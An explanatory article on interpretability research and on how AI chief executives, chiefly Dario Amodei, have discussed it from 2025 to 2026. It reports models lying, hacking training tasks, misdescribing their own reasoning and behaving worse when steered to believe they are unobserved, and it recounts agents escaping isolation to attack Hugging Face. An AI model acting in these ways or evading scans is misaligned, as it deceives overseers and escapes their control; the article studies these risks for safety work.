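# Interpretability as a public talking point of American AI chief executives

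## What is interpretability research?

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from what happens inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that make these models can inspect every number inside them but cannot explain why a model gives most of its answers. Since 2025 some heads of American AI companies, above all Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, have told the public that interpretability is a main way to make powerful AI safe. Chinese laboratories also work on interpretability, though some observers claim that the heads of Chinese AI companies almost never mention it.

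### Why developers cannot read their own models

A programmer who writes ordinary software decides what it will do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei gives the example of a video game, where a character speaks a line of dialogue because a person programmed it. Developers of a language model instead choose the general structure of the network, collect a very large body of text and choose a training method. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training method adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the prediction slightly. After enough repetitions, the model predicts well, using billions of weights that no person chose.

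Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the first researchers in the field, likes to say that such systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei compares them to a plant: the gardener supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of its research for general readers, the company does not understand "how models do most of the things they do".

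A model's answer does not show how the model reached it. When asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model will correctly answer "Austin". It may have stored the whole answer from a nearly identical sentence in its training text, or it may have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The answer is the same either way, but only a model that works in the second way is likely to handle combinations it has not seen before.

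### Explainability and mechanistic interpretability

Explainability is the older and broader aim of giving people reasons for an automated decision, whether or not those reasons come from the model's internals. Mortgage lending is a standard example, and Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions, which keeps opaque models out of the business. Widely used tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input, such as an applicant's income or existing debts, contributed to a particular result.

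Mechanistic interpretability researchers instead try to reverse-engineer the computations that a network has learned. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), researchers in the SHAP and LIME tradition ask why a model made one decision, while mechanistic researchers ask how the model solves a whole class of problems. The paper also describes a third tradition, in which researchers build models simple enough to understand from the start, such as decision trees. For the Dallas question, an attribution tool would probably show that the words "Dallas" and "capital" mattered most, whereas a mechanistic researcher would want to know what the model did with those words.

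The boundary is less clear than this suggests, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that researchers use the term "mechanistic" inconsistently. In Chinese, one word, 可解释性 (kějiěshìxìng), covers both explainability and interpretability. A Chinese official or executive who calls for 可解释性 may mean that a bank should explain its decisions to customers, or that researchers should study the inner workings of neural networks, and readers can tell which only from the context.

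### Neurons that respond to many things

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes on the result. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the results, called activations, change with every input. Most interpretability research studies the activations.

Early mechanistic work, from about 2014 to 2020, studied models that recognise images. Olah did this work first at Google and then at OpenAI. He and his colleagues found neurons that responded to recognisable things and could see how the network combined them. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay, describes a car detector that the network builds from neurons that detect wheels and windows. Reverse engineering networks was an unusual goal at the time. Olah said in a talk that year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that it "generally isn't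 what interpretability research aims to do". Olah and Amodei then left OpenAI to start Anthropic, where in 2021 they turned to language models. They soon found a few simple mechanisms, such as one for copying, and some neurons with a clear meaning. But Amodei recalls that the vast majority of neurons were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a neuron like that becomes active while a model reads the Dallas question, a researcher learns almost nothing from it.

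The leading explanation is superposition. On this account, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers call such a pattern a feature, and it can be pictured as a direction in space. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so a network can store many more features than it has neurons. When one feature is active, others look slightly active too, but this interference stays small as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Most text has nothing to do with Dallas, for example, so a Dallas feature seldom interferes with the others.

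Elhage, Hume and colleagues, including Amodei, demonstrated superposition in tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to store five artificial features in only two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Mathematicians are still working out the theory. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), superposition should work when there are far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are the natural candidates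 for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models that avoid the problem, but concluded that this approach would not work for language models. They explain why with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four possible situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first situation, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three options everywhere else, for an average error of about 0.8 on the usual measure. If the neuron responds to the first two situations, the model always guesses between two options, and the error falls to about 0.7. Training reduces the error, so it favours the neuron with the mixed meaning, even though this toy network has no superposition.

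### Separating the mixture into features

Since training does not produce clean neurons, researchers try to untangle the activity afterwards. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *x* is the list of activations at one point in the model, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction that belongs to feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. The autoencoder has many more features than the model has neurons at that point. Training penalizes both errors in reconstructing *x* and the total activity of the features. The second penalty makes the autoencoder represent each token with a few features and leave all the others at zero.

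In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a language model with a single layer and split its 512 neurons into 4,096 features, many of them easy to name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method also worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized product. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which on average fewer than 300 were active on any token. To find out what a feature stood for, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the proposed label fitted. When they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were significantly easier to interpret. For 82% of the features they examined, no single neuron tracked the feature at all closely, so looking at neurons one by one would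 have missed most of them.

The dictionary of features was far from complete, however. The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest one were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, which left only about 12 million that were. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in this model, but he appears to include the inactive ones. He also thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

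Templeton and colleagues showed that when a feature was strongly active, its concept was usually present. They had more trouble establishing whether a feature becomes active every time its concept appears, which matters to anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. They also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned readers not to make too much of them, since there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying".

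### Circuits: from Dallas to Austin

A circuit is a chain of features that together carry out a step of the model's reasoning. The best-known example is the circuit behind the Dallas question, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They posed the question as an unfinished sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin".

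The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes their method. The method starts with a replacement model, a copy in which some 30 million features stand in for the neurons. The copy is imperfect, so the researchers add correction terms for what it misses. For a given sentence, they then compute which features strengthen or weaken others, discard the weak connections and group features with similar meanings. The resulting diagram for the Dallas sentence has two branches. On one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. On the other, the word "capital" activates a group of features that push the model towards naming a capital city. The branches meet in features that produce the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found "shortcut" reasoning alongside this route, so the model was partly doing both of the things that seemed indistinguishable from outside.

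A diagram of the copy proves little about the original, so the researchers altered features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-city group hardly changed, and the model named capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a parallel sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step to reach its answer, because a purely memorised answer would not have changed.

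The Dallas example is also a success that the researchers selected. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the sentences they try, and even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic says that analysing a text of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. It is harder to determine how far such methods can serve as safety tests than whether they work on the Dallas example.

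### Probes and steering

A probe tests for a concept that researchers already have in mind, whereas with a sparse autoencoder they have to work out what the features mean afterward. To build a probe for Texas, a researcher would collect many sentences about places in Texas and many about places elsewhere, record the model's activations on each, and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier then labels the model's activations on the Dallas sentence as "Texas", the activations contain that information. The same method works for honest and deceptive answers if researchers have good examples of both.

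Probes are simple and take little compute, but Sharkey and colleagues list two weaknesses. First, probes need carefully chosen data, since a classifier may pick up an accidental difference between the two sets of examples. Second, simple probes detect correlations, so the information may be present in the activations without the model using it for the answer. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, like the swap of Texas for California.

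Researchers call that kind of intervention steering, which means raising or lowering a feature inside a running model to change what it does. The example that reached the public was Golden Gate Claude, in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed it at ten times its highest normal level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In a piece also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

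The company stressed that it had changed the activations directly, without instructing the model to play a part or training it further on texts about the bridge. The demonstration is therefore evidence that the feature influences what the model writes as well as responding to what it reads. Templeton and colleagues got a similar result with a feature for errors in computer code. When they turned the feature up, the model reported an error in a correct program, and when they turned it down, the model ignored a real one.

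### Reading what the model writes

Public discussion often confuses interpretability with chain-of-thought monitoring. Many recent models write out a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading that passage, usually with another automated system, and flagging signs of misbehaviour. The word "thoughts" adds to the confusion. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model's written text, while the title of Anthropic's summary of the circuits research uses it for activations. On the Dallas question, a reasoning model might write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", and a monitor could read the intermediate step there. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote just the answer, and the Texas step existed only in its activations.

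A model's written account of its reasoning can also be wrong. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. When the researchers gave Claude a cosine it could not easily compute, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of that calculation inside the model.

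Written reasoning is still worth reading because of how these models work. Within a single step, information passes through the layers in only one direction, so a model can carry intermediate results back to its earlier layers only by writing them down. Korbak and colleagues infer that on sufficiently hard tasks a model must use its chain of thought as working memory, which people can understand by default. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack". But a monitor may miss anything the model can do without writing, and Korbak and colleagues warn that new training methods or designs could make the text less legible or eliminate it.

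Checking whether a written chain of thought matches what happened inside the model is a task for interpretability, and so far researchers can do it only in isolated cases such as the sum. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures only how legible and complete the text is. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, suggest combining monitoring with interpretability by checking whether methods that look inside the model also pick out the words that a monitor treats as important.

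## What did Dario Amodei promise by 2027, and what has he said since?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He stated the goal in half a sentence, in a paragraph encouraging researchers to join the field, and did not say how to measure it. In his later essays, interpretability is one safety measure among several. When he discussed it again in January 2026, he gave no date.

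### The argument of April 2025

The essay was online by 24 April 2025, when the blogger Reece (2025) recommended it and quoted its comparison of interpretability to a medical scan. Amodei starts from the view that nobody can stop progress in AI, but people can influence the order in which companies build things and how they release them. He had already written about putting AI to good uses and making sure that democracies have it before autocracies do. To these he added the chance to understand models before they become overwhelmingly powerful, which he said he had come to focus on over the previous few months. In March he had spoken at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy institute, about American leadership in AI, innovation in an era of strategic competition and the outlook for new models, according to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

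Amodei's main claim in the essay is that many risks people associate with AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity" and would be much easier to deal with if developers could see inside their models. He applies this claim to four problems.

The risk he discusses at most length is misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Developers do not understand how their models work internally, so they cannot predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. They can test a model by talking to it, but he compares this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Opacity also makes it hard to settle whether the danger is real. By April 2025 researchers had made models lie in somewhat artificial experiments, but he knew of no solid evidence that a model had deceived people or sought power in a realistic setting. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling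 and others "laughably unconvincing", and he sympathised with both groups. If researchers could see a model planning to deceive, they would have the missing evidence.

Amodei's concern about misuse is that people will seek a model's help with biological or cyber weapons. Developers put filters on their models, but users keep finding ways around them, known as jailbreaks, and developers can't tell whether a particular jailbreak works until somebody tries it. He suggests that people who could look inside a model "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks" and establish what dangerous knowledge it has. This is the boldest claim in the essay, and he offers no evidence for it. It also applies only to models that a company runs on its own servers because, as he says in a note, anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

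He also argues that opacity keeps AI out of financial and safety-critical work, because a few mistakes could do great harm there and nobody knows the range of possible mistakes. His legal example, mortgage lending, fits less well, because a rejected applicant needs a reason in ordinary language. A map of the circuits behind the decision might help a bank's engineers but not the applicant. His scientific example is stronger. Models predict DNA and protein sequences well, but people often cannot understand the patterns behind the predictions and so learn little biology from them.

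The last problem is whether an AI system might be sentient, which he discusses mostly in a note. He thinks superficial pattern-matching would be a reason to doubt that models deserve moral consideration, and computation similar to that in an animal's brain would be a reason to think they do. A model's own reports would not settle the question, since developers might have accidentally trained it to pretend to be fine.

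Interpretability matters more for deception and sentience than for misuse and banking errors, which filters, conventional testing and simpler models can all help reduce. A model's words are unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive or sentient, so there is a much stronger case for examining something other than its words. Most of what Amodei goes on to propose concerns deception and power-seeking.

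### The brain scan and the test set

Amodei concedes that even a complete catalogue of a model's features and circuits makes nobody safer by itself, because researchers still need a way to turn that knowledge into a diagnosis. As evidence that they can, he cites an exercise at Anthropic in which one team deliberately introduced a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise was easier than a real check in one important respect, because the teams knew there was a fault to find.

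His long-run aim is a "brain scan" for models, which he also calls an "MRI for AI". A developer would scan a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and general cognitive strengths and weaknesses. The developer would then adjust the training and scan again, as a doctor might order MRIs before and after prescribing a drug to see whether it is working. Amodei thought such scans would likely become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models, such as those at "AI Safety Level 4" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable.

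Amodei uses the MRI comparison for two very different standards. Near the start of the essay, it stands for a tool that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. Later, it stands for a check-up with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems. A tool could meet the second standard without coming close to the first, just as a radiologist can spot a tumour without knowing how the brain produces thought. But radiologists can do this because they have compared many scans with what surgeons and pathologists later found. If Amodei was right that nobody had yet caught a model deceiving people in a realistic setting, interpretability researchers had almost no confirmed cases to compare their results with, apart from faults they had planted themselves.

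Amodei gives the most careful version of the proposal in a footnote. Machine-learning researchers train a model on one set of examples and measure it on another that it has not seen, called the test set, because a good score on the training examples might mean only that the model has memorised the answers. Amodei suggests treating alignment the same way. The methods that shape a model's behaviour, such as rewarding answers that people prefer, would serve as the training set, and interpretability would serve as the test set. Training might teach a model to appear aligned without being so, and interpretability can be an independent check on this only if developers keep it out of the training.

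This means developers should be "very hesitant" to train a production model directly on what interpretability tools detect. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active whenever a model lies, and they penalize that feature during training. The model can avoid the penalty by lying less, or by representing lies in some other way that leaves the feature inactive. Researchers then cannot tell from an inactive feature which of these happened.

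Amodei adds that developers should not consult the scan too many times while they are adjusting one production model, even if they never train on it directly. Imagine a scan that a deceptive model passes by luck one time in ten. If developers produce ten different deceptive versions, and the result for each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

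so a developer who keeps making changes until the scan comes back clean will often end up with a deceptive model that got through. Amodei says that information about the test leaks into training much more slowly this way than through direct training, but it does leak. This is a limit on his medical comparison. A tumour does not change its appearance because a doctor has scanned it before, whereas repeated scanning and retraining could select for a model that looks healthy.

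### The goal and the bet

In the same essay, Amodei made a forecast that is easy to confuse with the 2027 goal. He wrote that, on the field's current trajectory, he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. The essay appeared in April 2025, so the forecast is for 2030 to 2035, more than two years after the end of 2027 at the earliest.

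The goal and the forecast are compatible if the goal sets a lower standard, for example because detecting most problems in the models of 2027 is easier than diagnosing "even very advanced AI". They are also compatible if the goal is an ambitious target that Amodei did not expect Anthropic to meet without luck. The forecast assumes the trajectory at the time, while he introduces the goal by saying that Anthropic is "doubling down" on interpretability, which suggests he hoped extra effort would help. He does not say which reading he intended.

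Amodei's 2027 goal matches his expectation that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, which is why he describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He seems to have based the goal on when he thought the tool would be needed, and the forecast on when he thought researchers could build it. He adds that the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance in interpretability lets developers catch more problems.

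Nearly every word in the goal needs a definition before anyone can test whether it has been met. A tool is "reliable" only if it both catches real problems and seldom raises false alarms, and the goal includes no figure for either. Suppose developers examine a model for 1,000 possible problems, of which 20 are real. A tool that catches 19 of the 20 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 980 produces 68 warnings, of which 49 are false. Whether that is good enough depends on how much time the company has to investigate the warnings before release.

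"Most" is harder still, because nobody can count the problems that every method has missed. Researchers could plant known faults in test models and count how many the tool finds, as Anthropic did on a small scale, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. It is also unclear whether a serious problem counts for more than a trivial one. If all problems count equally, a tool that found 90 out of 100 faults, all harmless quirks, but missed a plan to deceive the developers would have detected most problems.

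The "problems" could be of many kinds. The check-up Amodei describes covers lying, power-seeking, jailbreaks and general cognitive weaknesses, which probably differ a great deal in how easy they are to detect inside a model. He also does not say whether the tool must find problems unaided or may confirm ones that testers already suspect, or whether the goal covers only Anthropic's models.

"By 2027" could mean by the start of that year, about 20 months after the essay, or by its end, about 32 months after. The start is the more natural reading, but people who set company goals often mean the end. Amodei did not say how the goal would be tested or who would judge it, so Anthropic could claim success and a critic could claim failure on the same evidence.

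### Three requests

Amodei asked for help from outside Anthropic in this race and wanted more people to work on interpretability. He encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, and mentioned that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from its own work. He thought the subject suited universities because it resembles basic science and researchers can study much of it without huge computing resources. He also thought neuroscientists in particular would find it much easier to collect data from an artificial network than from a brain. In a note he complained of cultural resistance in academia, citing reports, which he qualified with "if true", that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on grounds that seemed pretextual.

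He wanted light rules from governments. He argued that it made no sense to require such scans because they were so undeveloped that it was not clear what a law should require companies to do. He proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which of them behaved more responsibly, which he hoped would lead to a "race to the top".

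He also asked governments to use export controls to keep advanced chips from China. He had long supported such controls because he believed democracies must stay ahead of autocracies, and in this essay he added an argument from interpretability. If the United States and its allies had a clear lead as they approached very powerful AI, they could "spend" part of it on getting interpretability onto firmer ground before going further. He thought well-enforced controls could secure a lead of one or two years, which might determine whether a working scan existed in time. If China and the United States reached powerful AI at the same time, he argued, neither would be able to slow down.

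This argument works only if the controls produce a lead, companies use the lead to slow down, and interpretability matures in the time they gain. A lead over China does not remove the competition between American companies, and Amodei himself doubted that companies would slow down. In a footnote he wrote that he was "quite skeptical" that any slowdown was possible even among companies within democratic countries, given the economic value of AI, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with one's toe.

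Amodei's own dates also suggest that a two-year lead could be too short. If powerful AI was possible by 2027 and democracies spent the full two years on caution, they would reach 2029, but his forecast for a reliable scan begins in 2030. The extra time would be enough only if interpretability advanced faster than he was willing to bet, or if powerful AI came later than he feared. The case for export controls does not depend on this timing, since he called all three requests good ideas in their own right. Interpretability gave him an additional reason for a policy he already supported.

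In the footnote about the freight train, Amodei also wrote that a slowdown might become just barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged. He did not think such evidence existed in 2025, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun".

### One defence among four

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei covers five kinds of risk and discusses interpretability mainly under the first, the danger that AI systems act against human interests on their own initiative.

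He proposes four defences against that danger. Developers should train models to have a good and stable character; use interpretability to look inside them and check the result; monitor them in use and publish the problems they find; and support coordination across the industry, including legislation. He describes the training in more detail than the interpretability. Anthropic writes a document of values and principles, which it calls a constitution, and uses it throughout the later stages of training so that the model almost always follows it.

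Interpretability has a narrower role here than in the 2025 essay. Amodei was fairly optimistic that constitutional training would hold up in new situations, but said there was no way to know for sure, and that with risks to humanity it was important to seek safety in "several different, independent ways". Looking inside the model is one of them. In principle, he wrote, it lets researchers work out what a model might do in a situation they cannot test, and whether it is saying something it believes to be false. Instead of an MRI, he compared this to opening a clockwork watch, which may tick normally even though someone looking inside can see that a part is about to fail.

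He also gave a specific reason why ordinary tests are not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had sometimes recognised during pre-release evaluations that it was being tested. When Anthropic's interpretability team altered the internal activity of a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. This is a better argument for interpretability than the April 2025 essay offered, because the essay relied on an analogy to support the worry that a model might behave well only under observation. Researchers could hardly have obtained this result by questioning the model, since they had to change what it believed. However, the result shows that interpretability can expose a weakness in other tests, and it remains unclear how many problems a scan would find on its own.

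His claims about practical use also grew. In 2025 Anthropic had "begun experimenting" with using interpretability to diagnose faults. By January 2026, according to Amodei, it had begun using mechanistic interpretability to audit new models before release, looking for deception, scheming, power-seeking and a tendency to behave differently when evaluated. He gives no success rate for these audits.

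The passage contains no target date for interpretability, but Amodei does set one for the training method. He calls it a feasible goal for 2026 to train Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution". Because he was still willing to announce dated technical goals, the absence of the 2027 goal from his explanation of what interpretability is for is more noticeable.

Amodei also describes the relation between training and scanning more loosely in the later essay. He says constitutional training and interpretability are most powerful when developers use them together in "a back-and-forth process" of improving Claude's training and then testing for problems. That is compatible with his earlier footnote if developers go back and forth only a few times and do not train on the scan itself. But he does not repeat the footnote's warning that too much back-and-forth can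 spoil the test.

His arguments about misuse and China changed in a similar way. In 2025 he hoped that looking inside models would make it possible to block all jailbreaks. In 2026, when he explains how Anthropic tries to keep Claude from helping with biological weapons, he points to classifiers, separate systems that detect and block dangerous material. He still wants to deny China chips so that democracies have a buffer they can "spend", but he now says they would spend it on "building powerful AI more carefully, with more attention to its risks", and he does not single out interpretability. He also proposes a common legal framework to address competition among American companies.

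Interpretability's drop from the title of one essay to a few paragraphs of another proves little, because the first essay was devoted to that one remedy and the second is a long essay on five kinds of risk. The changes in his reasoning are better evidence that interpretability has become less central to his argument. He no longer traces most of the risks to opacity, and he can now make his case for a buffer without mentioning interpretability.

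### From transparency to mandatory tests

Interviews from this period are weak evidence of the same thing. In early 2026 Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a long interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Its chapters cover the scaling of models, the spread of AI through the economy, computing power, profits, regulation and competition with China. No chapter heading is about interpretability, but an interviewer chooses many of the subjects.

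In his next major essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the risks of AI were now clear enough to justify binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose computer security abilities had alarmed governments and companies. He proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test the most powerful models for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse a release.

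He never mentions interpretability in this essay, even in the notes, although in 2025 he had addressed governments specifically about it. He had asked them to make companies disclose how they used it, and had opposed mandatory scans because the practice was too immature. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory testing and no longer discussed whether scans had matured enough to be part of it. One could defend the omission, since lawmakers can require a test for loss of control without prescribing the method, and an evaluator might well choose to look inside the model.

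Part of his earlier request had been met by then. He reported that Anthropic had helped pass laws in California and New York requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, and had supported another in Illinois. He also asked for tighter export controls, coordinated among allies, citing military and economic power and the danger of repression by autocracies. He did not mention the idea that controls would give interpretability research more time.

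### Time for safety to catch up

In September 2026, Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In January he had called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and saw room for at most a slight moderation.

He gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. They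 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to be the most likely source of a smoking gun, because he thought a model's behaviour alone would leave people arguing. In 2026, before any scan had changed his position, he was persuaded by the agents' dramatic and visible failure and by how quickly the technology was moving. Interpretability may still be useful for explaining such an incident.

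In the essay, Amodei includes interpretability among the things developers should do with the extra time. He says the trouble with proposals for a pause in 2023 was that nobody could say what the time was for, since the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He argues that an extra year or two would be valuable now. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposed uses as operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. La Tercera gives nearly the same list.

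He also wrote that developers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside their models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He had made a similar admission in 2025, when he said that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of the concepts in one model. But he sounded less optimistic than he had seventeen months earlier, when he felt that researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way".

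Amodei now looked first to people for an independent check on alignment. The first step of his plan was for each leading company to give outside evaluators, such as staff of the non-profit METR, access like that of employees, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. According to Infobae, the evaluators would have desks in the company's offices, badges, company computers, and the right to publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his explanation that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

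In 2025 Amodei was worried that a model might deceive its developers, and he hoped for a scan that would serve as a test uncontaminated by training. Embedded evaluators mainly address a different risk, that a developer might mislead the public or itself. They can see into a model only as well as the company's tools allow, so they do not replace the scan he had hoped for, though they could report on whether it works.

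In November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing in general. Interpretability is not one of the five, but he mentions looking inside models in his opening argument. He says there that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. His website biography still described Anthropic as dedicated to AI that is "steerable, interpretable and safe".

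The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. That claim depends partly on how well developers can look inside their models, and Amodei himself said in September that they could see very little.

If "by 2027" means before the start of 2027, less than two months remained when he published Part 2. He does not mention the goal in the opening arguments of either pacing essay, anywhere in the June essay, or in the January passage on interpretability. He also does not set a new date in any of them or say that the old one no longer applies.

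## What do Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and other chief executives say about it?

Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman run Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies that Amodei urged in April 2025 to put more resources into interpretability. Both men have described it as useful and unfinished. Hassabis mainly describes it as a new science similar to the study of the brain, while Altman has called it one part of a larger package of safety work. In five public conversations between 2024 and 2026, neither presented it as the main way to make AI safe.

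### Hassabis and the study of the brain

Hassabis was a neuroscientist before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In the introduction to a Stanford podcast, McDowell (2026) and a colleague recall that Hassabis's doctoral research found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, lost the ability to imagine a rich scene as well as to recall the past.

He drew on this background on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2024, when Patel asked him a detailed question about the workings of AI models. Hassabis replied that the available techniques were not sophisticated enough to answer it, and that "a lot more research needs to be done" on the mechanistic analysis of what these systems represent, which he sometimes calls "virtual brain analytics". He compared it to fMRI, which measures blood flow to show which regions of a brain are active, and to single-cell recording,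 in which an electrode records one neuron. He thought many techniques from computational neuroscience would help, and he praised the work of Chris Olah of Anthropic.

Researchers can record every neuron in a language model at every step, but few of those neurons have a clear meaning on their own. Hassabis's doctoral research suggests a closer parallel between neuroscience and interpretability. He learned what the hippocampus does by studying people in whom it was damaged, much as researchers learned what Claude's Dallas features do by suppressing them. Researchers can also restore the features and repeat the test on the same sentence, whereas neuroscientists cannot restore a damaged hippocampus.

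Hassabis made his comparison more than a year before Amodei proposed an "MRI for AI". Amodei had in mind a doctor's scan that tells the developer whether something is wrong, while Hassabis was thinking of the instruments scientists use to find out how a brain works. A research instrument can be valuable for years before it is reliable enough for diagnosis, so Hassabis committed himself to much less than Amodei did.

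Hassabis returned to the subject at a San Francisco conference of founders and researchers hosted by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, whose *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates the event to 20 April. The interviewer asked whether AI would give rise to new sciences, as the Industrial Revolution had given rise to thermodynamics. According to ChainCatcher's *Sequoia Interview with Hassabis* (2026), he answered that the analysis of AI systems would become a full discipline, a kind of engineering science. He expected the systems to become as complex as the human brain, and said that researchers were still far from being able to understand them thoroughly. He described mechanistic interpretability as only the beginning of the new field.

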